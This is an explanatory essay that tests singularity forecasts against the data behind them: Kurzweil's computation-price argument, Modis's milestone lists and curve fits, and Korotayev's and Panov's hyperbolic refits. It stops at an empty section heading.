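# Has the exponential trend behind singularity forecasts held up? Predicted milestones and what happened

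## What do singularity forecasts claim, and which curves do they rest on?

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life in ways no one can predict. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula's value goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Its use for human history goes back to a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled that they had talked about the acceleration of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". The words are Ulam's, though later writers often quote them as von Neumann's. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, takes "appearance" as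 a strong hint that von Neumann thought the singularity an illusion. One remembered sentence is weak evidence for that reading, and it gives no date or curve.

The best-known forecast comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and that the singularity will follow around 2045. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Kurzweil treats passing as the mark of human-level intelligence. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates but puts more emphasis on one version of the singularity, in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and extend their minds many millions of times over.

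The 2045 date rests mainly on the falling price of computation. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument. Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add 10²⁶ computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. He places the singularity only in the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second and a year's production will be a billion times today's human total. AI Impacts finds no reason in the argument for choosing a billion. If adding the equivalent of all human intelligence each year does not transform society in the 2030s, it is unclear why a larger addition later should.

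Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil allows at most fifteen years for them, or about six months each. At the yearly doubling he reported in 2005, they would take until the early 2060s, more than fifteen years past 2045. The 2045 date therefore depends on the doubling time getting shorter as computing grows.

### The law of accelerating returns and its four claims

Kurzweil bases the expected speed-up on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance helps produce the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives a small model of this for computing, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the stock of knowledge about building computers. V is proportional to W because better knowledge makes better machines, and W grows at a rate proportional to V because better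 machines help engineers learn. Together, these assumptions make both quantities grow by a constant percentage a year. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes that percentage rise.

The first step of the algebra is sound, but the conclusion is already in the assumptions. If each new piece of knowledge takes more computing than the last, the same loop gives slower growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) cites a version of this worry from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and he called this the "complexity brake".

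Four claims run together in this case, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The broadest claim is that the great turning points of history come at ever-shorter intervals. In Kurzweil's chart, the gaps shrink from two billion years, between the first life and the first cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. He draws partly on the 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis distilled from other people's lists. To test the claim, someone has to set the rule for what counts as a milestone before looking at the spacing, and then see whether new milestones arrive when the trend predicts.

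A narrower claim is that particular technologies improve exponentially. In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, while the general rate of innovation doubles every decade. Testing this claim requires a long run of measurements in a unit that does not change. Even an excellent record would not establish the claim about milestones, since chips could double in power every year for decades without producing another event on the scale of the printing press. Kurzweil also expects every technology to level off and a successor to take over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. A slowdown in one technology therefore does not refute the claim unless someone has said beforehand how long the wait for a successor may last.

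Kurzweil also claims that the growth rates themselves rise. In the 2001 essay he reported that computing speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing. Doubling times that keep shrinking would support this claim, but a constant doubling time, however short, would count against it, even though the technology would still be improving exponentially. Modis offers a more ordinary explanation for the pattern, which appears when Kurzweil divides performance by price. If performance rises along one S-curve while price falls along another, the ratio can steepen for a time even if nothing sustains the acceleration.

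The claim about AI concerns a cause rather than a trend. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Walsh, who quotes both, expected AI to pass human intelligence in thirty or forty years but doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. He points out that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. The improvements may also shrink. A system that gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth of its original ability, and so on, can keep improving forever without ever reaching double that ability.

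So a more capable AI system is weak evidence for runaway improvement. Better evidence would come from comparing each round of improvement with the one before, and separating the AI's contribution from those of its human designers and a larger supply of chips.

Kurzweil connects this last claim to the first. One objection is that milestones cannot keep arriving faster than people can think. Kurzweil replies that machines will be doing the thinking by then, so the trend can continue. But the milestone forecast then depends on the AI runaway, and the past milestones can hardly serve as proof that the runaway will happen, since they were all the work of nature or people.

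### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every unit of time. A simple example is 2ᵗ, which doubles each time t increases by one. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate also rises, fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a finite date. Walsh gives the example 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The same curve stretched tenfold in time, 10/(10 − t), becomes infinite at t = 10. Logistic growth, the S-curve, looks exponential at first, is fastest at its midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling. One example, with a ceiling of 100, is 100/(1 + 99 × 2⁻ᵗ).

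| Time t | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 2.5 | 39.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 5 | 72.1 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | infinite | 91.2 |

The hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three almost to the end, but its doubling time keeps halving. It takes 5 units of time to go from 1 to 2, then 2.5 to reach 4, then 1.25 to reach 8. These times never add up to more than 10, so infinitely many doublings fit within 10 units of time. The exponential curve takes one full unit for every doubling, so it stays finite at any given time. At t = 100 it has reached about 10³⁰.

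A quantity's growth rate can keep rising without the quantity ever becoming infinite. The hyperbola reaches infinity on a finite date because its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so at size 8 it grows eight times as fast as at size 1. Kurzweil's "double exponential", whose growth rate grows exponentially with time, eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date.

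Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite, though extreme. In 2024 he called the singularity a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend at their present level of intelligence. Because his forecast contains no mathematical singularity, he had to choose a threshold to get a date.

In practice, the logistic is hard to distinguish from the exponential early on. At t = 2 they differ by 3 per cent, less than the error in most historical data, but by t = 8 the exponential is more than three times as high. Modis holds that every exponential in nature is the early part of a logistic. Kurzweil agrees for any single technology, and in the 2001 essay he also accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, though he does not expect civilisation to approach that limit this century. Both men therefore believe in a ceiling but disagree about how far off it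 is, and the early part of a curve gives very little evidence of that.

Forecasters usually draw these curves on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On this axis, an exponential is a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. A logistic curve starts as a straight line and then flattens. A hyperbola bends upwards and becomes vertical at the date when its value becomes infinite. A double exponential also bends upwards but stays finite at every date, so an upward bend alone does not show that a curve will reach infinity on a particular date.

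Walsh also cautions that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if intelligence is measured by its logarithm. Unlike computations per second, which have a natural scale, intelligence has no agreed scale, so a claim that it grows exponentially means little until its author specifies one.

Kurzweil's milestone charts use logarithmic scales on both axes and count time backwards from the present. A straight line on such a chart does not indicate exponential growth. A hyperbola produces a straight line if time is counted backwards from the date at which the hyperbola goes to infinity.

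### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the pace of innovation and the power of information technology were both starting to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. An exponential on an ordinary chart appears to have a knee, where the line turns from flat to steep, but its position depends on the vertical scale. When Modis draws a single exponential four times, changing only that scale, the knee could well be at time 70 in the first drawing and is at time 7 in the last.

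An exponential has no knee, or point where it turns steep, because every stretch of it is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length. Multiplying 2ᵗ by 1,024, for example, gives the same curve moved ten units to the left. From any date on the curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that the world had entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s, nearly two decades after he first predicted that the knee was near, but the shape of the curve cannot show whether either date was right. Other curves do have landmarks: a logistic has a midpoint, and a hyperbola has a date at which it goes to infinity.

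The "knee" of an exponential curve makes some sense as a description of when people notice growth. Kurzweil recalls that hardly anyone outside the field noticed when the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, but a decade later the same fourfold growth, from 20 million to 80 million, was conspicuous to everybody. Such a threshold can have a date, but the date depends on how large a technology must be before it affects many lives, and working that out requires knowledge of the technology and its users.

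Modis himself uses the knee to make a forecast. He takes world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip, marks where each seemed to become explosive, and compares that level with the ceiling of the matching S-curve. He concludes that a trend grows less than a hundredfold after its knee, far too little for Kurzweil's singularity. But his knee for population is at 28 per cent of the ceiling if the explosion began around 1950, and at 8 per cent if it began in the middle of the seventeenth century, as some historians have it. If the knee's position depends on the observer's judgement, any ceiling estimated from it does too.

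## How was a list of historical milestones turned into a forecast?

A chart showing that major events have become more frequent does not by itself predict when future ones will happen. To make a forecast from it, someone has to decide which events count, find a quantity to measure and choose a curve to extend. Modis did all three in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), published in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* three years before Kurzweil used the same data in *The Singularity Is Near*.

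Modis wanted to know whether complexity has grown according to a single law since the Big Bang. He drew on the idea of "punctuated equilibria" from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who proposed that evolution consists of long periods without change interrupted by short bursts. If that is right, complexity rises in steps, each marked by a milestone. He first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve fitted them, but critics objected that the choice of events could be biased, so he looked for lists made by other people.

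### Thirteen lists and 302 dates

Modis found twelve lists. They include the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Three of the twelve deal almost entirely with human ancestors. Modis added his own list, partly because the others had so little on the twentieth century. Only he and Boyer were answering the study's question, which was to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. The others had drawn up timelines for their own purposes, and Modis treats an event's presence on a timeline as a vote for its importance.

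The lists disagree on dates. They place the Big Bang anywhere from 13 to 20 billion years ago, and one puts the invention of writing 40,000 years ago while another puts it 5,000 years ago. Sagan's list places events on a calendar that compresses 15 billion years into one year. Modis points out that Sagan seems to have filled the calendar's slots one by one, so for long stretches the spacing of events reflects the calendar rather than the history. A day on the calendar represents about 41 million years, and Sagan's entries come roughly every 40 million years from the first worms to the early primates. A second represents about 475 years, and the entries come roughly every 500 years from the first dynasties of Egypt onwards.

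Modis combined the lists by sorting all the dates, 302 by his count, into time bins that get wider towards the past. He chose the widths so that each bin held one cluster of dates, and the peak of each cluster became the date of one of 28 canonical milestones. The first is the Big Bang, at 15.5 billion years before 2000. The last four are the Industrial Revolution (223 years before 2000); modern physics, electricity and the automobile (100); DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (50); and the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome (5).

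Each milestone stands for a cluster of events, so its date may not fit any of them well. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs is dated to 65 or 66 million years ago in the lists that include it. Its milestone is dated to 55 million years ago because the cluster also contains early primates that lived later.

The bins also affect the result. If each bin is a constant factor wider than the next one towards the present, and each yields one milestone, the intervals between milestones will shrink by about the same factor. The crowding towards the present was already in the lists, which contain far more recent events than ancient ones. If 302 dates were spread evenly over 15 billion years, they would fall about 50 million years apart, and every bin for human history would be empty. The bins make the crowding regular, and a forecaster extends that regular pattern into the future.

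### How an interval becomes a jump in complexity

Complexity has no agreed unit. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, cites a count of 31 definitions. In 2002 he got round the problem by defining importance instead:

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

His reasoning is that a milestone matters more if it adds more complexity, and also if the world then stays unchanged for longer. He calls both relations intuitively obvious. He then assumes that all 28 milestones are about equally important, since each belongs to the small group of the greatest events and their differences should be modest by comparison. With importance fixed at the same value I for every milestone, the formula turns round:

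ΔC = I / ΔT

Here ΔC is the jump in complexity at a milestone and ΔT is the interval to the next milestone. If the interval halves, the jump doubles. The jump for the Internet, the last milestone, can't be calculated yet because no one knows when the next milestone will come, so the 28 milestones give 27 jumps.

Modis asks early in the paper how much complexity the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, added compared with human speech. By his formula, speech added about 131 times as much, because the Cambrian cluster came 218 million years before the next milestone and the cluster with spoken language came 1.66 million years before its successor. By the same formula, the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy added 40 million times as much complexity as the cluster containing the formation of the Earth and the origin of life.

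Such a number cannot be checked within the study, because the study has no measure of complexity apart from the intervals. Calculating complexity from the intervals depends on the assumption that all the milestones are equally important. If the origin of life was a million times more important than the transistor, the ratio falls from 40 million to 40. In the 2024 paper, Modis proposes defining complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, but he keeps the 2002 values, which come from the intervals.

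Kurzweil objected that complexity sometimes fell, as in mass extinctions, even though the intervals between milestones kept shrinking. In his 2006 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis replied that an extinction opens the way for new species, so that by the next milestone the world is more complex than it was before the catastrophe. That may be true of the dinosaurs' extinction, but his answer still makes the size of the gain depend on how long the recovery took to produce an event that somebody listed as a milestone.

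The forecast requires only that the intervals between the listed events follow a curve, so it can be made without referring to complexity. The assumption that the milestones are equally important is then needed only to describe the next one, which would be as big as nuclear energy or the Internet.

### Two curves through the same points

The jumps would lie flat for billions of years and then rise almost vertically if plotted against calendar time. Modis concluded that no exponential or logistic function of time could describe them. He therefore put the milestone number n on the horizontal axis, so that the step from the Big Bang to the first stars is as wide as the step from the transistor to the Internet. With the jumps on a logarithmic scale, the points then lie roughly on a straight line.

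When the intervals between milestones shrink by a constant factor, the pattern is exponential in the milestone number n but close to a hyperbola in calendar time. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* also treats it as a hyperbola.

The exponential that fits best is

ΔC = exp(0.7554n − 23.749)

where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. In the units of the paper, I comes out at almost exactly 1, so the predicted interval in years is simply 1/ΔC. Each interval is 47 per cent as long as the one before.

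For the alternative, Modis supposes that the total complexity of the universe follows an S-curve with a ceiling M. The jump at each milestone is then the slope of that S-curve, which traces a bell:

ΔC = Ma / [(1 + exp(−a(n − n₀))) × (1 + exp(a(n − n₀)))]

with M = 0.1375, a = 0.7735 and n₀ = 27.89. The last of these constants is the midpoint, where the jumps are largest and the intervals shortest. Milestone 27 falls in 1950 and milestone 28 in 1995, so 27.89 corresponds to about 1990. The shortest interval the curve allows is a little under 38 years.

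The two curves are much alike early on, and the argument is about the end. The table compares the last observed intervals with the values from the formulas, all in years.

| n | Main events | Years before 2000 | Interval to next | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Fall of Rome, zero and decimals | 1,440 | 901 | 587 | 432 |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 276 | 210 |
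| 25 | Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| 26 | Modern physics, electricity, automobile | 100 | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| 28 | Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown | 13 | 38 |

Up to milestone 27, each interval in the table is well under half the one before, so the pace was increasing slightly faster than the exponential requires. The next interval is 45 years, only slightly shorter than the 50 before it. Among these rows, the logistic fits better than the exponential only there, though it also fits better at some earlier points, around the emergence of Homo sapiens and the invention of agriculture. Modis wrote in 2024 that the two curves describe the data comparably well except at the most recent point, where the exponential overestimates the jump.

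Modis compared the fits with chi-square, which divides each point's miss by the error expected there, squares the results and adds them up. A satisfactory fit gives a value near the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of points minus the number of constants adjusted. The exponential gave 28.3 on 25 degrees of freedom and the logistic 20.2 on 24. He translates these into confidence levels of 30 and 70 per cent. Each is the probability that random scatter would produce a fit at least that bad if the curve were true, not the probability that the curve is right, and the two add up to 100 only by coincidence. Neither is low enough to reject a curve.

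The difference between the two scores is stronger evidence for the logistic than "70 against 30" suggests. Adding one constant lowered chi-square by 8.1, and a drop that large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But this calculation holds only if the error bars are right. For most milestones, Modis took the error from the spread of dates within the cluster. Milestones 27 and 28 each rest on a single entry, from his own list, so there was no spread to measure. For such cases, he writes, he "arbitrarily" assigned the average error of the others.

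The comparison between the two curves depends heavily on the size of that assigned error. On the logarithmic scale, the 45-year interval is far from the exponential's 29 years and close to the logistic's 42. If the error on this interval were about 16 per cent, the interval would account for all of the 8.1 difference between the curves, but at 32 per cent it would account for only about 2. The rest of the logistic's advantage would then have to come from older milestones, whose error bars depend on how closely a handful of timelines agree.

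In a rough check that gives all 27 intervals between the canonical dates equal weight, the published exponential fits slightly better than the published logistic. The squared errors in the logarithms add up to about 3.8 for the exponential and 4.2 for the logistic. The preference for this particular logistic therefore came from the weights and the averaging across lists. The check doesn't refute logistic growth in general, because an exponential is a logistic whose midpoint is infinitely far away, so a logistic refitted with equal weights would do at least as well.

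The exponential predicts a last interval of 29 years, but Modis's dates give 45. Reasonable changes to the dates of the last events would not make them fit. Counting to 1995 from the first nuclear bomb in 1945 or from Sputnik in 1957, the interval could be 50 years or 38. Adding one event would make the dates fit much better. Kurzweil's own chart includes the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web. If it is added fourteen years before Modis's date for the Internet, the 45-year interval splits into 31 and 14 years, close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential predicts.

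The evidence that history has passed its fastest point depends heavily on whether the personal computer counts as a separate milestone or as part of a larger one. The method provides no way to decide, because it is based on the assumption that milestones are equally important and includes no measure of a candidate's importance.

One of the paper's reviewers pointed Modis to a separate list of thirteen "critical transitions" from a book by Richard Coren. A logistic curve fits these very well, with a midpoint around 1860. Modis calls the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good for so coarse a list, but concedes that it must be due to chance. Another reason for caution, which he does not give, is that both midpoints fall just before the end of their lists, at event 12.83 of 13 for Coren's and 27.89 of 28 for Modis's. Two cases prove little, but the midpoint may reflect where the list stops. One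 test would be to cut the canonical list off at the Renaissance and see whether the fitted midpoint stays near 1990.

### Two schedules and a moving start

The curves predict the intervals between milestones, and adding those intervals to the date of the last milestone gives the forecast dates. In the 2002 paper, Modis counted from 2000, which puts the next milestones on the logistic curve around 2038, 2083 and 2152. But by his own definition an interval starts at the previous milestone, and he dated the last milestone, the Internet, to 1995. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a chapter in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Modis (2012) counted from 1995, and the 2024 paper repeats the resulting dates.

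| Milestone | Exponential from 2000 | Exponential from 1995 | Logistic from 2000 | Logistic from 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2013 | 2009 | 2038 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2020 | 2015 | 2083 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2023 | 2018 | 2152 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2024 | 2020 | 2276 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2025 | 2021 | 2521 | 2515 |

Counting from 1995 instead of 2000 makes little difference to the logistic forecast, whose next interval alone is 38 years long. It matters much more to the exponential forecast, because all its remaining intervals add up to only about 25 years. The next one is 13.4 years long and each later one is 47 per cent as long as the one before, so the total is 13.4 / (1 − 0.47), however many there are. Every remaining milestone has to arrive before the end of that period, which is called the accumulation date. Counting from 2000 puts it at 2025, which the 2002 paper rounds to 2026, and counting from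 1995 puts it at 2020. The later tables use slightly different complexity values from the 2002 paper, which move the 2020 date to about 2021.

The 2012 chapter mixes the two starting dates. Its table puts milestone 33 in 2021, but its text predicts a milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that. The abstract predicts more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, which only makes sense if the count starts around 2000. Anyone testing the exponential has to specify which starting date they are using, and 1995 follows from the definitions.

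Even then, the date is less firm than the formula suggests. The fitted curve is a function of milestone number and contains no calendar dates, so someone has to pin it to a known event. Pinning it to the Industrial Revolution at 1777 gives an accumulation date of 2021, while pinning it to the events of 1900 gives 2015 and to those of 1950 gives 2004. The curve pinned to 1950 also puts the Internet in 1979. Re-pinning it to the Internet's arrival in 1995 ignores that sixteen-year delay and postpones all the later milestones. A forecaster who re-pins the curve after every late milestone can keep the accumulation date in the future indefinitely.

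Modis acknowledged in 2012 that the uncertainty in the date "could easily be more than 20 years". Twenty years is nearly as long as the period in which the exponential trend places the rest of history's milestones.

The logistic has no accumulation date. After the next interval, the predicted gaps between milestones lengthen to 45, 69, 124 and 245 years, and later to thousands. Since the S-curve is symmetrical, its future mirrors its past, and Modis infers that the universe is about halfway through its life, with some 15 billion years to go. He considers this compatible with the solar system lasting about another 5 billion. The two figures concern different objects, and a curve fitted to 27 intervals between events on one planet is not evidence about the lifetime of the universe.

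Modis argued that the exponential schedule was absurd because it implied that people born in the 1940s would live to see all the change that could ever take place. That is a good reason to doubt that the intervals will keep shrinking by the same factor, but it doesn't imply that they will lengthen again in mirror image. They could level off at forty or fifty years for centuries, and the next milestone would then come in the late 2030s or the 2040s, close to the logistic's date. A milestone at that time would therefore not show that the pace of change was falling unless the interval after it was longer.

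By 2006 Modis was putting much less weight on the curve-fitting, remarking that "there are too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". That year he forecast that the next milestone would come between 13.4 and 38 years after 1995, so between 2008 and 2033. A later section considers whether anything since 1995 qualifies.

### Kurzweil's charts and Modis's complaint

Kurzweil opened *The Singularity Is Near* with four charts of this kind. Two, both called "Countdown to Singularity", show each event's time before the present on the horizontal axis and the time to the next event on the vertical axis. One has logarithmic axes and the other has linear axes, according to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page on the book's website. Kurzweil chose the events in these two charts himself. The third chart combines fifteen lists, and the fourth shows Modis's 28 canonical milestones.

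On the logarithmic charts the points fall along a fairly straight diagonal, which Kurzweil interprets as continual acceleration. The line is straight partly because of the choice of axes. If an event happened 1,000 years ago, the next one can have come at most 1,000 years later, unless it is still in the future, so no point can lie above the line where the interval equals the age. In 26 of Modis's 27 cases, the interval is between 35 and 75 per cent of the age, and differences of that size are barely visible on a scale that runs from years to billions of years. The chart can still rule out even spacing, which would produce a horizontal line. But any list with roughly one event for each halving of the time before the present will produce the diagonal, whether its author picked the events well or badly.

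Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked events to fit the line. He wrote that the line does not depend on his selection, because lists from many other sources show the same acceleration. The book uses Modis's data to support this argument, which holds only if the lists are independent.

In his 2006 review, Modis said that he had tried to gather independent lists of milestones but "did not succeed very well". Boyer had sent his list without dates, and Modis had supplied them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. The remaining lists had heavily influenced both of these lists. Some of the sources were weak, including an assignment that a biology professor had posted on the Internet for his class. Only Sagan's list gave dates from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. The others covered the periods their authors specialised in, so an event's weight depended partly on how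 many specialists worked on its period.

The problem with dates went further than the review reports. In the appendix to the 2002 paper, Modis states that he also supplied the precise dates for Sagan's list and the American Museum of Natural History's. Some approximation was unavoidable, since a calendar slot or a museum display has to be converted to a number before it can be plotted. Even so, Modis was involved in dating four of the thirteen lists, including his own.

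Modis's sharpest complaint is that Kurzweil's fifteen lists are not all independent sources. Thirteen are Modis's and another is Coren's. The remaining one, he says, is the average of the thirteen, which Kurzweil took from a second article and plotted as a further source. An average adds no new information, and it is bound to agree with the lists it came from on a chart meant to show agreement between sources. In 2012 Modis counted twelve of the fifteen timelines as independent.

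Some of the review is less fair. Modis claims that all the data for the charts in Kurzweil's first chapter came from his two articles, but the "Countdown" charts show Kurzweil's own selection. *The 21st Century Singularity* points out that a prototype had appeared in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, a year before Modis published. Modis also accuses Kurzweil of neither checking the data nor estimating the uncertainties. In his endnotes, Kurzweil does repeat several of Modis's own warnings, including those about the arbitrary error bars and the doubtful assumption that the milestones are equally important, and he corrects the date of the dinosaurs' extinction. But he gives no sign there that these problems weaken the conclusion.

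These flaws do little to weaken the modest claim that people who list great events include more from recent times. Sagan and the museum both did so for purposes unrelated to Modis's study, though the pattern could reflect how people remember history as much as how it unfolded. The flaws weaken the forecast much more, because it depends on the exact length of the last few intervals, and only one of the thirteen lists, Modis's own, supplied the milestones of 1950 and 1995.

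Kurzweil based his 2045 date for the singularity on the price of computation, not on the milestones. Extending the exponential through Modis's points would have given a date about twenty years earlier, when Kurzweil's other curves put computers far below the power he thought necessary. The two lines of evidence in his book therefore both support a general acceleration but imply different dates for the singularity.

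Kurzweil replied in a comment published with Modis's 2012 chapter. He complains that Modis attacks a thesis he never held, since his book says that individual technologies follow S-curves. He writes that the law of accelerating returns concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technologies, so the chapter's examples of growth levelling off, such as car accidents and the American economy, are irrelevant to it. He does not mention the milestones, the fifteen lists or the double-counted average.

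If the law covers only information technologies, as that reply defines it, then the Cambrian explosion and the Renaissance don't belong on the milestone charts as evidence for it, just as car accidents don't count as evidence against it. Kurzweil could answer that he regards evolution as an information process, and his reply quotes a passage from the book that extends exponential growth to biological and cultural evolution. In that case, both the milestones and Modis's objections to them are relevant.

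## Is the milestone curve exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped?

Modis and Kurzweil both call the accelerating curve through the milestones exponential. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev thinks that is the wrong name. In a 2018 article, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he refits Modis's dates and gets a hyperbola that goes to infinity in 2029, whereas an exponential never reaches infinity on any date. The two curves have the same form when plotted on the same axis. Their names differ because Modis plots his curve against the milestone number and Korotayev plots his against the year.

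### From waiting times to rates

Kurzweil's charts plot the time from each event to the next. Korotayev plots one divided by that time, so a wait of 50 years becomes a rate of one fiftieth of a milestone per year. He drops the Big Bang, as Kurzweil did, which leaves 27 milestones and 26 intervals. On logarithmic axes a hyperbola is a straight line if time runs backwards from the right date, so he looks for the date that gives the best straight line. The result is

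rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The fitted power of (2029 − t) is actually 1.003, which he rounds to 1.

Because the constant is close to 2, the formula gives about one milestone per billion years at 2 billion years before 2029, one per millennium at 2,000 years before, and one per century at 200 years before. Korotayev is right that this is not exponential in calendar time, because an exponential rate would double at regular intervals. This rate took a billion years to double when 2 billion years remained, but only a century between 1829 and 1929.

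He reports an R² of 0.999 for the fit, meaning that the fitted line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data.

### A second list, from Moscow

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a similar list at about the same time as Modis, and neither knew of the other's work. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, names 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. A Russian version adds the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He describes their dates with the formula

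tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where n is the number of the revolution, T is the length of the whole process and t* is the date at which the revolutions pile up. His best value for α is 2.67, which makes each phase about 37 per cent as long as the one before. His date for t* is 2004, give or take 15 years.

Korotayev's 2018 article compares Modis's and Panov's lists. Modis used Western sources, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists, and no source appears in both bibliographies. Only the origin of life, four billion years ago, has the same name and date on both lists. Both have an entry for 1950, but Modis's covers DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, while Panov's is the shift to an information economy. The lists roughly agree on agriculture and the Renaissance, but their dates for the Cambrian explosion differ by more than 100 million years. At least seven of Modis's milestones,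 including the first flowering plants and the first orangutans, have no counterpart in Panov's list.

Korotayev fits Panov's list in the same way and gets 1.886/(2027 − t), with an R² of 0.9991. He writes that he seriously doubted both men's choices of events and dates until he saw how closely the two equations agreed.

The agreement is good evidence that Modis did not create the acceleration through his choice of sources. It is weaker evidence about the last few thousand years, the only part of either list that affects whether the curve goes to infinity in 2004 or 2029. For human history, Panov followed the periods of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. Panov says that Diakonov had already written that history was accelerating towards a "singularity", and that Kapitza had proposed that it sped up by a factor of 2.5 to 3 at each step. Panov's recent dates therefore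 come from people who already saw the pattern he was looking for. He calls his list a hypothesis because no exact method exists for choosing the events, and he allows each date to move by up to 30 per cent.

The predicted date also depends on the fitting method. From essentially the same list, Panov gets 2004 and Korotayev 2027. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives 2016 from a third fit. For Modis's list, the paper reports 2058, but it counts his "years before 2000" as years before 2020, and correcting this gives 2038. Its method in effect divides the last interval by a slope fitted to the whole list and adds the result to 1950. For Modis's list, the result is 45/0.513, or about 88 years, so each extra year in the last interval would make the predicted date about two years later.

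### Why Modis's exponential is a hyperbola

Suppose that the interval after some milestone is d years long and that each later interval is a fraction r of the one before. The time x from that milestone to the accumulation date is then

x = d + dr + dr² + dr³ + … = d/(1 − r)

The sum is finite as long as r is less than 1. Rearranging gives d = (1 − r)x, and the rate is one divided by the interval:

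rate = 1/d = k/x, where k = 1/(1 − r)

This is Korotayev's equation, with x as the time left before the singularity. Intervals that shrink by a constant ratio therefore always produce a hyperbola in calendar time. The same steps work in reverse, so any hyperbola of this form with k greater than 1 produces such intervals.

In Modis's fitted exponential, each interval is 47 per cent as long as the one before, so k is about 1.9, close to the constant Korotayev found for Panov's list. For Modis's list, Korotayev found a constant of 2.054, which makes each interval 51 per cent as long as the one before. The two fits to Modis's list differ mainly in their accumulation dates, which are about 2020 for Modis (counting from 1995) and 2029 for Korotayev.

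Bellina and colleagues offer a reason why the ratio might be constant. They build on the "adjacent possible", the biologist Stuart Kauffman's term for everything that a system could produce next by combining what it already contains. If M things exist and a combination of i of them succeeds with probability αⁱ (this α is unrelated to Panov's), the expected number of successes is about (1 + α)ᴹ. Each new thing therefore multiplies the rate of innovation by the same factor, which is Modis's exponential in milestone number. The fit to the milestones doesn't test this explanation, because the team chose this version of the model knowing that the milestones follow a hyperbola, and then set α to match the data. For population, which follows a different hyperbola, they used a version that combines only pairs.

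### The dates that the hyperbola implies

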